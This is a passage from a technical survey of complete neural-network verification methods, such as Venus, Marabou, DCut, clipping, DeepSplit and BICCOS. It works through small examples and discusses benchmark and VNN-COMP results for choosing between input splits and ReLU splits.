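These constraints force a = z if δ = 1 (the active case) and a = 0 if δ = 0 (the inactive case). Before branching, Gurobi lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the triangle relaxation. After an input cut, a ReLU that becomes stable needs no δ, and one that stays unstable gets a smaller triangle.

Venus also looks for dependencies, which are pairs of unstable ReLUs where a particular state of one forces the state of the other. Each dependency rules out one of the pair's four joint states, which removes a quarter of all combinations of ReLU states.

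To find dependencies between two neurons in the same layer, Venus sets one pre-activation to zero and computes the range of the other. On the box [0.5, 1] × [−1, 1], both ReLUs of the two-neuron network are unstable. Where x1 + x2 = 0, the other pre-activation, x1 − x2, equals 2·x1, which is at least 1. The same is true with the neurons swapped. So the two boundaries never cross inside the box, and if one ReLU is inactive, the other must be active. On the full square, the boundaries cross at the centre and there is no such dependency, so the input cut created it without fixing either ReLU.

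Dependencies between layers arise because an inactive ReLU outputs zero and so contributes nothing to the next layer. Botoeva and colleagues give the example of a second-layer neuron that takes the output of one ReLU, at most 2, and subtracts the output of another, at most 1. Its pre-activation ranges over [−1, 2], so it is unstable. If the ReLU being subtracted is inactive, the pre-activation can't be negative, so the second-layer neuron is active.

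Venus passes each dependency to Gurobi as a linear inequality. "If A is inactive, B is inactive" becomes δ_B ≤ δ_A, and "if A is inactive, B is active" becomes δ_A + δ_B ≥ 1. Venus searches for dependencies while Gurobi is branching, because ReLUs affect each other more often once the solver has fixed some of them. A dependency found on one branch may be false on another, so Venus adds terms that make the inequality trivial outside the branch where it was found. Too many inequalities slow the solver down, and on MNIST Venus did best when it ran the search on only about one in 4,000 to 7,000 of the occasions when Gurobi allowed it.

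### Venus's results

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with Neurify, with a version of Marabou that predates the 2020 ReLU-based partitioning, and with NSVerify, which gives the problem to a MILP solver without cutting the input. Each problem had a one-hour time limit. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are fully connected, with two and three hidden layers.

| Verifier | ACAS Xu, of 172 | MNIST, of 100 | CIFAR-10, of 100 |
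|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 170 | 100 | 100 |
| Neurify | 167 | 65 | 76 |
| Marabou | 156 | 0 | 0 |
| NSVerify | 6 | 95 | 100 |

Botoeva and colleagues take the gap between Venus and NSVerify on ACAS Xu as evidence that MILP solvers benefit from input cuts when there are few inputs. The dependency analysis did not contribute to the gap, because they had switched it off for ACAS Xu. But the gap is probably exaggerated, because each benchmark also had a total limit of 24 hours, which NSVerify reached on ACAS Xu. That is enough time for only 24 problems that each run for the full hour, so NSVerify may never have started most of the 172 problems. Venus and NSVerify also differ in other ways, and Botoeva and colleagues did not run Venus on ACAS Xu with the cuts turned off.

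They ran that test on MNIST. Each version below adds something to a plain MILP. "Ideal cuts" are extra inequalities that tighten the linear relaxation. The average time covers only the images that every version solved.

| Version | Solved, of 100 | Average time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MILP | 98 | 38 s | 13,555 s |
| Input splitting | 98 | 43 s | 11,410 s |
| Dependencies | 98 | 26 s | 9,729 s |
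| Ideal cuts | 100 | 36 s | 6,778 s |
| Ideal cuts and input splitting | 100 | 37 s | 8,278 s |
| Everything | 100 | 27 s | 5,953 s |

Input splitting on its own increased the average time per image but reduced the total time. Adding it to the ideal cuts increased both. Dependencies reduced the average time by about a third. Botoeva and colleagues conclude that input splitting is not effective with many inputs, which agrees with Marabou's results. No version has everything except input splitting, so it is unclear whether the complete Venus would be faster on MNIST without it.

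Later work kept the MILP solver but changed the steps before it. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021) extends Venus's dependency analysis and replaces the input cuts with ReLU splits. It splits the ReLU that has the most other ReLUs depending on it (the largest k in the earlier count), fixes those as well, and repeats this to a set depth before calling the solver. *Solution-Aware Vs Global ReLU Selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) first runs α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on β-CROWN, with a short time limit to settle the easy problems. It then passes the rest to a partial MILP, which treats only a selection of the ReLUs exactly. This reduced the number of undecided problems by up to 40 per cent, to between 8 and 15 per cent of the total, on networks with up to 2 million parameters.

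### Reusing refuted cases on smaller boxes

When a call in Marabou's split-and-conquer times out, the inner solver has usually closed some branches already. The original method discards them and searches each smaller box from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues changed Marabou to keep them. Each closed branch gives a conflict, which is a set of ReLU phases (active or inactive). The solver has shown that no input in the box both has those phases and violates the property.

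A conflict found on a box remains valid on every box inside it. The solver has shown that no input in the original box has those ReLU phases and violates the property, and every input in the smaller box is also in the original. A ReLU's phase at a given input depends only on the network and the input, so it is the same in both boxes. The conflict may not hold on a larger box or on the other half of a cut, because those contain inputs outside the original box.

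The two-neuron network and the property y ≤ 2.5 show how this saves work. Suppose the solver refutes two cases on the full square, the first ReLU inactive, and the first active with the second inactive, and then runs out of time. Marabou then splits the input and reaches the box [−1, 0] × [0, 1], where x1 − x2 is never positive, so the second ReLU is inactive. The two earlier conflicts now rule out both phases of the first ReLU, so Marabou finishes the box without needing a bound on the output.

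Marabou uses a SAT solver for this reasoning, a program that finds true-or-false assignments satisfying a set of logical conditions. At each node of the search, after the usual bound propagation, Marabou gives the SAT solver the phases known so far. If they contradict the stored conflicts, Marabou closes the branch. Otherwise, the conflicts may force further phases, which Marabou adds as linear constraints. Venus's dependencies are conflicts between two phases, and these conflicts hold whatever the property is, so by the same argument a verifier could also reuse them on smaller boxes.

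Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on input splitting with queries from the training of a Lyapunov certificate. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system. If the number keeps falling as the system moves, the system is sure to reach its goal. Their function was a neural network. The system was a spacecraft with a four-dimensional state, and its learned controller had to dock it while avoiding unsafe states. Training alternated with verification, and each counterexample the verifier found became new training data.

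The complete training run produced 680 queries. Marabou solved 189 of them without input splitting, and Elsaleh and colleagues excluded these because conflicts can't be reused until the input is split. Marabou first tried each of the other 491 with a 5-second limit. After each timeout, it split the widest input range in half and multiplied the limit by 1.5, up to 1,200 seconds in total.

| Version | Solved, of 491 | Average time |
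|---|---|---|
| Without reuse | 489 | 84.1 s |
| With reuse | 491 | 43.9 s |

This is a speed-up of 1.92 times, and it can be credited to the reuse because the two versions of the verifier differ in nothing else. Excluding the 189 easy queries inflates the figure only slightly. They took at most about 5 seconds each, so including them with equal times for both versions would still give a speed-up of at least 1.87. The exclusion does mean that 28 per cent of the queries in the training run gained nothing.

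On average, Marabou recorded only 7.9 conflicts per query, and these closed a branch or forced a phase 1.7 times. Either step can remove a large subtree if it happens near the top of the search. That could explain how so few steps halved the time, but the averages don't show whether they happened that early.

Reusing conflicts also helped on a network with 784 inputs when the box shrank in every direction at once. Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest pixel change that leaves an MNIST classifier's output the same, testing one size of change after another. The box for a smaller change lies inside the box for a larger one, so conflicts found for the larger change also hold for the smaller one. Marabou completed the search within the time limit for 185 of 1,000 images with reuse and 160 without it, and the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds.

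The stored conflicts could be stronger, because Marabou records every phase on the closed branch, including any that weren't needed for the refutation. If it has split ReLUs A, B and C but the phases of A and C alone rule out a violation, the recorded conflict still applies only when B is also in the same phase as before. Elsaleh and colleagues leave finding minimal conflicts to future work because it would take more analysis.

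## Cutting the input region along neuron boundaries

Marabou and Venus cut the input box first and split ReLUs afterwards. But splitting a ReLU in the first layer also cuts the input region. The neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs, so the points where it equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs. This hyperplane needn't be parallel to any side of the box.

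Bisection can only approximate a slanted boundary with smaller and smaller boxes. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) keeps to axis-parallel cuts but argues, as Kern and colleagues later did, for choosing them based on the ReLUs whose relaxation is inexact. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, cut along the neuron's boundary.

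### Turning the axes

Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs, x and y, both in [0, 1], as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). The property is that the output never exceeds 1. The first ReLU is active on the whole box and the second is unstable, so the relaxed bound is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. The property holds with zero margin, so bisection never finishes, as with y ≤ 2 in the two-neuron network. A single cut along y = x proves the property, because the output is y on one side and x on the other.

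Each side of this cut is a triangle, but bound propagation works on boxes. Hjort and Rezine therefore describe the region in new coordinates, one of which is proportional to the neuron's pre-activation. In this example, the coordinates can be s = y − x and t = x + y. (Hjort and Rezine also divide both by √2, which preserves lengths.) The ReLU is active where s ≥ 0, so the cut is now parallel to an axis. For the active side, a linear program bounds each new coordinate subject to every cut made so far on the branch, giving s in [0, 1] and t in [0, 2]. An extra linear layer in front of the network converts s and t back to x and y, so ordinary bound propagation can run on the extended network.

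The new box only approximates the triangle. It includes the point s = 1, t = 2, which is x = 0.5, y = 1.5 in the old coordinates. This point is outside the original square, and including it makes the bound 1.5 again. Hjort and Rezine's verifier, DCut, therefore follows each pass in new coordinates with one in the old coordinates, keeping the neuron limits already found. In this second pass, DCut treats both ReLUs as active, so the output is y, which is at most 1.

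In this example the improvement comes entirely from the second pass, and a plain ReLU split would have worked just as well. The new coordinates matter when the bound must use the split conditions, as in the two-neuron network's property y ≥ −0.5 when both ReLUs are active. In the coordinates z1 and z2, that case is the box [0, 2] × [0, 2] and the output is z1 + z2, so the lower bound is 0. A box fits this case well because the two boundaries are perpendicular. With d inputs, a box has only d pairs of parallel sides, so after many cuts in different directions its sides can't line up with all of them.

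### Boundaries that bend

Deeper in the network, a ReLU's boundary is not flat, because it bends wherever an earlier ReLU changes phase. Suppose a third neuron takes the output of the two-neuron network and subtracts 1, so its pre-activation is

z3 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1.

On the square, its boundary runs from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), then straight down to (0.5, −0.5), and then to (0, −1).

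A verifier can follow such a boundary exactly if it cuts the region one layer at a time. Once it has cut along all the boundaries of one layer, the next layer's boundaries are flat on each piece. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) does this for two-dimensional regions, splitting each polygon until every piece lies on one side of each boundary. The running time can be exponential in the worst case, but the method was efficient on real networks.

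DCut avoids following the bends. It uses the lower and upper formulas that bound propagation has already computed for the neuron, and makes up to three subproblems:

- where the lower formula is at least zero, the neuron is certainly active
- where the upper formula is at most zero, it is certainly inactive
- in the strip between them, the neuron remains unstable

A linear program checks whether each part contains any inputs. It stays small because it involves only the inputs and the cuts, not the whole network. For a first-layer neuron, the two formulas are the same, so the strip shrinks to the boundary.

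The strip can also cover the whole box. Neurify's lines give x1 − 1 ≤ z3 ≤ x1 + 1 on the full square, so the third neuron is certain to be active only on the edge x1 = 1 and inactive only on the edge x1 = −1. Cutting on this neuron does not help until the verifier has made other cuts that tighten the bounds on earlier neurons. So Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that DCut finishes. Whether it does depends on the quality of the formulas and on which neurons it picks.

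### Fewer subproblems, more time

Hjort and Rezine built DCut on ReluVal's code, using Neurify's relaxation, and compared it with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. DCut needed fewer subproblems on 93.53 per cent of the instances. To prove the property about distant, slower intruders on one network, ReluVal closed 621,592 subproblems and DCut closed 17,532. On another network, for the property about an intruder directly ahead and approaching, ReluVal closed 33,000 and DCut closed 64.

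DCut did not always produce shallower trees. For the property about distant intruders, it produced fewer closed subproblems on 86.36 per cent of networks but lowered their average depth on only 22.72 per cent. Hjort and Rezine suggest that slanted cuts settle some regions early and leave the difficult ones to be split further, or that their rule for choosing neurons, which scores them by their limits and weights, is poor.

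DCut was faster than ReluVal on only 11.58 per cent of instances, because solving linear programs takes time. It also had little time to save, since it solved 90.62 per cent of the instances in under ten seconds, with an average of 0.69 seconds for those. Hjort and Rezine propose using a less computationally intensive method by default and switching to slanted cuts for properties that depend on strong correlations between inputs.

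The direction of the cuts may not explain the whole reduction in the counts, because DCut also keeps bounds from earlier passes and bounds each subproblem more than once. If the ReluVal in the comparison used its original symbolic intervals, some of the reduction comes from Neurify's tighter linear relaxation, which had already made a large difference by itself. Comparing DCut with a version restricted to axis-parallel cuts would have isolated the effect of direction.

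### Clipping the box

A verifier can also keep the input box aligned with the original axes and shrink it to fit a slanted constraint, which *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) calls clipping. When the verifier splits inputs, the constraint comes from a bound that has just failed to prove the property.

In the two-neuron network, bound propagation on the full square gives y ≤ x1 + 2. This proves y ≤ 2.5 only where x1 ≤ 0.5, so any violation must have x1 > 0.5. The verifier can therefore clip the square to the box where x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and compute a new bound there. The new bound is y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which proves the property without a split. Clipping needs two bounds in total, while bisection needed three boxes and five bounds.

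In general, the verifier has a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0 that every input still of interest must satisfy. To find how large x_i can be when a_i is positive, it sets every other input to whichever of its limits makes the left side smallest. What remains is a limit on x_i:

x_i ≤ (−c − Σ_{j≠i} min(a_j·x_j)) / a_i,

where each minimum is over that input's range. If a_i is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit. For one constraint the result is the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs, and computing it takes only a few operations per input. With several constraints, the verifier applies each one and keeps the tightest limits. If a lower limit ends up above an upper limit, the box contains no inputs of interest and the verifier drops it.

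Repeated clipping can replace many splits. Bisection needed 58 boxes to verify y ≤ 2.001, but ten clips in a row are enough if the bound is recomputed after each one. When the margin is zero, as it is for y ≤ 2, the process still never ends, because each clip only halves the remaining range of x1.

Zhou and colleagues found that it usually works better to split a box first and then clip both halves with the parent's constraint. This can make up for a badly chosen split. In the example, halving x2 left both halves with a bound of 8/3. Clipping x1 to [0.5, 1] lowers both bounds to 7/3, which completes the proof.

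### Clipping with ReLU conditions

When the verifier splits ReLUs, the split conditions are the constraints. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with

f = ReLU(x1 − 7·x2 + 6) − ReLU(5·x1 − x2 − 7),

where x1 lies in [−1, 2] and x2 in [−2, 1]. Both ReLUs are unstable. If the first is inactive, then x1 ≤ 7·x2 − 6, which is at most 1, and x2 ≥ (x1 + 6)/7, which is at least 5/7. The box shrinks to [−1, 1] × [5/7, 1]. On this box the second pre-activation is at most −19/7, so the second ReLU is inactive too and f is exactly 0. One ReLU split has therefore fixed a second ReLU by way of the input box. (The property f ≥ 0 holds in this case but not in the other, where the input (2, 1) gives −1.)

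For deeper neurons, Zhou and colleagues reverse how Hjort and Rezine use the upper and lower formulas. If z ≥ 0, the upper formula must be at least zero, and if z ≤ 0, the lower formula must be at most zero. Every input in a case satisfies that case's condition, so two subproblems are enough, though their boxes may overlap. For z3, neither condition removes any of the square, but the verifier still fixes the neuron's phase in each case.

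Shrinking the box, like bisecting it, has little effect when there are many inputs. If n inputs contribute equally to a neuron's range, a split condition shrinks the box only if it keeps less than 1/n of that range, which is about 0.13 per cent for 784 inputs. Verifiers therefore need a different way to use split conditions on image networks.

Zhou and colleagues call their version complete clipping and call the box-shrinking method relaxed clipping. Complete clipping uses a multiplier, like those in β-CROWN, to apply a constraint directly when computing a neuron's limits l and u. Implementations of β-CROWN normally use the multipliers only for the final output and keep the initial limits inside the network, because optimising the multipliers for thousands of neurons takes too long. With a single constraint, however, the best multiplier is always either zero or a value that makes one input's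 coefficient zero, so the verifier can find it by sorting these values. In the example above, complete clipping lowers the second neuron's upper limit from −19/7 to −3, the exact value.

With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time and may not reach the best bound. It fails to prove y ≥ −0.5 with both ReLUs active, because the bound improves only if both multipliers increase together. Relaxed clipping also fails there, since neither ReLU's condition alone shrinks the square. Adding the output constraint would complete the proof. A violation needs x1 < −0.25, so the first ReLU's condition requires x2 > 0.25 and the second's requires x2 < −0.25, and these cannot both hold. Zhou and colleagues use output constraints with input splits and split conditions with ReLU splits, but they don't test the two kinds of constraint together.

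### Reductions under input splitting

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and ran it on three competition benchmarks that the verifier solves by splitting inputs. Besides ACAS Xu, they used LSNC, which concerns the stability of neural controllers, and NN4Sys, which uses networks from computer systems. The relaxed version below clips after splitting, and the complete version uses both methods.

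| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Time, no clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96 per cent on LSNC, 79 per cent on ACAS Xu and 52 per cent on NN4Sys. Running time fell by only 27 per cent on LSNC and rose by 80 per cent on NN4Sys, because each subproblem took longer. Relaxed clipping reduced the number of subproblems by less but saved time on all three benchmarks.

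Two instances account for nearly all the time saved on ACAS Xu. On one, α,β-CROWN ran out of time without clipping but finished in under ten seconds with it. On the other, relaxed clipping cut the time from 19.2 to 2.6 seconds. The remaining instances took about one second each with or without clipping, although clipping roughly halved the number of subproblems.

The time savings were clearer on much harder problems. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN could not verify within three days that a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor model was stable. Verification took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

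### Reductions under ReLU splitting

Zhou and colleagues report the average number of subproblems per verified property for networks on which α,β-CROWN splits ReLUs. These are some of their results for β-CROWN with and without clipping. The CNN-A networks are small convolutional classifiers, and OVAL22 is a set of difficult CIFAR-10 properties.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without | With | Reduction | Verified without | With |
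|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 12,621 | 1,037 | 92% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 2,066 | 299 | 86% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,536 | 153 | 90% | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 831 | 188 | 77% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| OVAL22 | 30,950 | 20,191 | 35% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 2,713 | 2,396 | 12% | 71.0% | 74.0% |

The averages cover only the properties that each version verified. Where clipping verified more, its average probably includes harder properties, so the averages may understate the reduction in time. The first two rows give the fairest comparison because both versions verified the same share of properties. In those rows, the average time fell from 5.26 to 1.35 seconds and from 1.25 to 0.62 seconds.

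Complete clipping also needs to be limited to selected neurons on image networks. On another of the CIFAR-10 networks, refining every unstable neuron cut the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 1,882 but doubled the average time to 8.2 seconds. Refining only 20 neurons per layer, chosen by the relaxation penalty in BaBSR's score, left 4,462 subproblems but kept the time at 4.2 seconds, and the verifier proved 86 properties instead of 84. On LSNC, by contrast, the time kept falling as Zhou and colleagues refined more neurons, up to all of them.

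## How competition verifiers choose

In the clipping experiments, α,β-CROWN split inputs on ACAS Xu and ReLUs on image networks. A general-purpose verifier needs a way to tell such problems apart before the outcome of either search is known. VNN-COMP's benchmarks are varied enough to show how the leading tools do this. The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total, and their networks have from one input to more than a million.

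### The rules

In the table below, the rules for PyRAT, NeuralSAT and CORA come from the teams' own descriptions of their tools, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce. The entry for α,β-CROWN comes from the clipping experiments, the one for Marabou from the 2020 tests by Wu and colleagues, the one for nnenum from Kern and colleagues, and the one for VeriNet from a 2021 paper. Marabou and VeriNet did not enter the 2026 competition.

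| Verifier | What decides the kind of split | Result |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | the benchmark | inputs for ACAS Xu, LSNC and NN4Sys, ReLUs for image networks |
| PyRAT | the size of the network and problem | inputs for smaller ones, ReLUs for larger ReLU networks |
| Marabou | the benchmark | inputs for ACAS Xu, ReLUs for image networks |
| NeuralSAT | no setting that varies by benchmark | ReLUs, with no stated switch to inputs |
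| nnenum | no choice to make | always ReLUs |
| VeriNet | a score, recomputed for every subproblem | ReLUs, though the score also covers inputs |
| CORA | no choice to make | inputs and neurons at the same time |

None of the tool descriptions in the 2026 report gives the number of inputs at which a tool switches between input splitting and neuron splitting. PyRAT's team, for instance, doesn't define "smaller". Venus's thresholds are published, but they only determine when it stops splitting the input box.

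α,β-CROWN has a third option for smaller networks, which is to compute tight limits for every neuron and then give the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. NeuralSAT works like a SAT solver, treating ReLU phases as true-or-false choices and learning from the combinations it refutes. nnenum computes the set of values that each layer can take, in a form that can store linear constraints, so a ReLU split simply adds one more constraint to the set.

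α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou all settle on one kind of split before the search begins and then keep to it. Swisa and Katz criticise verifiers for doing the same with their rules for picking a ReLU. They argue that nobody can know in advance which rule will suit a problem, that the best rule may change as the search moves on, and that a fixed rule learns nothing from earlier queries about the same network. The first two objections apply just as well to the choice between inputs and neurons.

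Marabou has one rule that changes with depth, Pseudo-Impact, which favours ReLUs whose earlier splits had a large effect. Near the top of the tree there are too few earlier splits to judge by, so the first splits follow a special strategy. Swisa and Katz found that this strategy worked well on networks with few inputs. They used it for the first three splits in all their experiments, including those with their learned rule, so their results compare the rules only deeper in the tree.

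### DeepSplit: one score for inputs and neurons

VeriNet is the exception in the table because its score can rank an input against a neuron. In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio start from the relaxation error that each unstable ReLU adds, −ul/(u − l). The verifier carries this error through the later layers as a separate term, so it can compute how much of the final bound's looseness comes from each neuron. Splitting the neuron removes that amount, which they call the direct effect.

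There is also an indirect effect. Removing one neuron's error narrows the ranges of later neurons, which shrinks their own errors. For neuron i the score is therefore

s(i) = direct(i) + Σ_j α_ij · s(j),

where the sum runs over the unstable neurons in later layers and α_ij estimates the fraction of neuron j's error that would disappear. If neuron i adds a positive error e to neuron j's upper limit u_j, the estimate is e/u_j, since the error would vanish completely if the upper limit fell to zero. The verifier computes the scores from the last layer backwards.

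An input has no relaxation error, so its direct effect is zero, but halving its range narrows the neurons that depend on it. For an input of width w, the estimate becomes

α_ij = c · w / (2(u_j − l_j)),

where c is the size of the input's coefficient in neuron j's formula. This is the share of the neuron's range that the halving should remove.

The earlier example with z3 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1 is deep enough to show both effects. Let the network's output be ReLU(z3). On the full square, every pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2], so each ReLU has an error of 1. The upper bound on the output is 2, but the true maximum is 1.

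The third ReLU feeds the output directly and scores 1. The first ReLU has a direct effect of 0.5, because the third ReLU's line has slope 1/2 and so passes half of the first's error to the output. The first ReLU also accounts for 1 of the third ReLU's upper limit of 2, so α is 0.5 and the indirect effect brings its total score to 1. The second ReLU scores the same. Without the indirect effect, the first two ReLUs would look half as useful as the third.

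Both inputs score lower, so the verifier would split a ReLU. The formulas for all three neurons contain x1 with a coefficient of 1, and each contributes 1/4, so x1 scores 0.75. The third neuron's formula, x1 − 1, doesn't contain x2, so x2 scores 0.5.

That is the wrong choice here, at least for the first step. Halving x1 lowers the worst bound from 2 to 5/3, while splitting any one of the three ReLUs leaves a case whose bound is still 2. In that case the ReLU is active, so its slope rises from 1/2 to 1, and at the worst corner the increase cancels the error that the split removed. The score leaves out this third effect, which Henriksen and Lomuscio call the propagation effect. They omit it deliberately because their experiments suggested that it has little impact in ReLU networks, and an example with three neurons is no evidence against that.

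DeepSplit was about 10 to 100 times faster than the leading tools of the time and timed out on 21 to 34 per cent fewer problems. Henriksen and Lomuscio had also tightened the bounds and changed how the linear solver uses split constraints, so the score accounts for only part of the improvement. These figures also don't measure the effect of mixing input and neuron splits. The published algorithm always splits the chosen node at zero, which makes sense for a ReLU but not for an input.

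### What the number of inputs misses

A rule based on the number of inputs reflects how quickly boxes multiply under bisection. But the number of ReLU cases and the way the inputs enter the problem also matter.

nnenum shows how much the results can vary among networks with few inputs, because it always splits ReLUs. The table gives the number of properties that three tools proved in the 2026 competition. The last column is the highest number that any tool proved.

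| Benchmark | Inputs | nnenum | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 262 | 387 | 418 | 418 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 3 | 39 | 50 | 50 |

On ACAS Xu, nnenum proved everything that any tool proved, without a GPU and with less than two minutes per instance. On TLL Verify Bench, which has even fewer inputs, it proved only 3 of 20 properties. These networks are built from many linear functions of two inputs, and the largest has 67 million parameters. A square input region can therefore contain a huge number of ReLU cases, which gives bisecting the input an obvious advantage.

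On two ACAS Xu instances, nnenum's running time varied far more than PyRAT's. nnenum took 0.99 seconds on one and 77.5 seconds on the other, while PyRAT took 2.06 and 1.93. Both tools proved both properties. If PyRAT's team counts ACAS Xu as a small problem, as seems likely, these times are some evidence for splitting inputs, even on a benchmark where splitting ReLUs also succeeds. The comparison isn't controlled, because the tools ran on different hardware and compute bounds differently.

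The 2026 results contain no equally clear example of ReLU splits outperforming input splits on networks with few inputs. The best candidate is still TwinStream, the artificial test by Bunel and colleagues, where the two verifiers that bisect inputs performed worst on networks with as few as five inputs.

In SAT ReLU, the two kinds of split are less distinct than usual. Each network encodes a logical formula with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables, which are its inputs. Each input ranges over [0, 1], but a second output rejects any value other than exactly 0 or 1. Halving an input's range separates these two values, so one cut is enough to decide its variable. The network has one ReLU for each clause of the formula and two for each variable, so it has more ReLUs than inputs. A hundred inputs would normally be too many for bisection, but here the problem is to decide the inputs, and splitting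 ReLUs doesn't avoid that.

The size of a network's input layer can also be misleading because a property need not let every input vary:

- The networks in the Collins RUL benchmark, which predict how long an aircraft component will last, have 400 to 800 inputs. The robustness properties change only 2 to 16 of them.
- The distribution-shift benchmark has 792 inputs, but 784 of them are the pixels of a fixed image. That leaves eight numbers, which control how the image is distorted.
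- The properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs, range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. A setting for the whole benchmark can't suit both extremes.

A verifier can deal with these cases by counting only the inputs whose range has a positive width. This doesn't work when the problem is written in a way that hides how few quantities are free. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves slightly along one axis or turns about another. This is a one-dimensional change, but the specification gives separate limits for each of 5,376 pixel values, and a verifier can't recover the camera position from those limits. The cGAN benchmark instead exposes the free quantities by placing an image generator in front of the network that evaluates the image, so the verifier works with five inputs rather than thousands of pixels. Neurify's brightness and contrast tests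 on DAVE used the same idea.

The number of inputs also stays the same when someone makes the hidden layers harder. The Relusplitter benchmark takes an existing network, such as one from ACAS Xu, and rewrites it so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation z ranges over [1, 3], so it is stable. Since

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

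a network can compute the same value with two ReLUs that are both unstable. A rule that looks only at the inputs treats the old and new versions alike, although the second has a larger relaxation error. Venus's stability ratio would register the difference.

### What competition scores can show

α,β-CROWN won both tracks in 2026, but its wins don't show that it chose the right kind of split for each benchmark. No team ran its verifier both ways, so the results contain no comparison in which only the split changes.

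The teams also choose their settings with the benchmarks in mind. In the 2025 competition, they fixed their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). This stops a team from tuning to individual test instances, but the team can still try both kinds of split on similar instances beforehand and keep the faster one, especially as many benchmarks return year after year. The team behind NNV, which came fifth in 2026, adjusts its method to each benchmark. A competition score therefore reflects both the tool and its developers' knowledge of the tests, which someone using the tool on a new network doesn't have. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their aims for future competitions.

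NeuralSAT's score is weak evidence of how much tuning matters, even though its developers say that it runs on every benchmark without tuning. It came fourth, with 1,725.5 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers on two benchmarks. If it had left those instances unanswered, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third, ahead of PyRAT. Much of the remaining gap to α,β-CROWN comes from benchmarks on which the tools differ in many ways besides tuning.

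The scores also don't show differences in speed. Finishing early earns no bonus, so α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the runner-up, Vibecheck, all received the full 100 points for ACAS Xu. A poor choice of split that made a verifier ten times slower would not lower its score if it still finished in time.

### The cost of each subproblem

The better kind of split is the one that finishes first, even if it needs more subproblems. If a ReLU case takes 32 times as long to bound as a box, input bisection can create up to 32 times as many subproblems without taking longer. That allows five more levels of halving, or one extra cut for each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network.

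Boxes are quick to bound because they all have the same form. For an ACAS Xu network, a box is ten numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each of the five inputs. Every box goes through the same calculation, so a GPU can process a large batch at once. The verifier doesn't need a record of which cuts produced each box.

For each ReLU case, the verifier has to store which neurons it has split and whether it fixed each one as active or inactive, and this list differs from branch to branch. A GPU can still process many cases together, as β-CROWN does, but tuning β-CROWN's multipliers takes several passes through the network.

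Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, describe BICCOS, a part of α,β-CROWN that makes use of this history. If the verifier proves the property for the case where neurons A and B are both inactive, BICCOS records this as an inequality of the kind that Venus uses for dependencies, with δ equal to 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one:

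δ_A + δ_B ≥ 1.

The inequality holds throughout the original problem, so it can tighten the bounds on branches where the verifier hasn't split A or B. Proving a box safe doesn't tighten the bounds elsewhere, because the proof covers only the inputs in that box.

Using these inequalities adds bookkeeping. On a branch where A is already inactive, δ_A becomes the constant 0, and on another branch it may be 1. Rewriting every inequality for every branch would take too long, so BICCOS keeps one shared set and changes the bound calculation to account for the neurons that each branch has fixed. It also tries to drop neurons from an inequality if the proof works without them, since a shorter inequality rules out more cases. All this adds work to each ReLU case, but it can save time overall by closing other cases sooner.

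### Scepter: the same boxes in less time

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of changing only how much computation each box takes. It runs the same input-splitting procedure, with the same search settings, using two programs to compute the bounds, auto_LiRPA (the library on which α,β-CROWN is built) and the paper's own system, Scepter. Both compute DeepPoly bounds, which pass a lower and an upper linear formula through the network.

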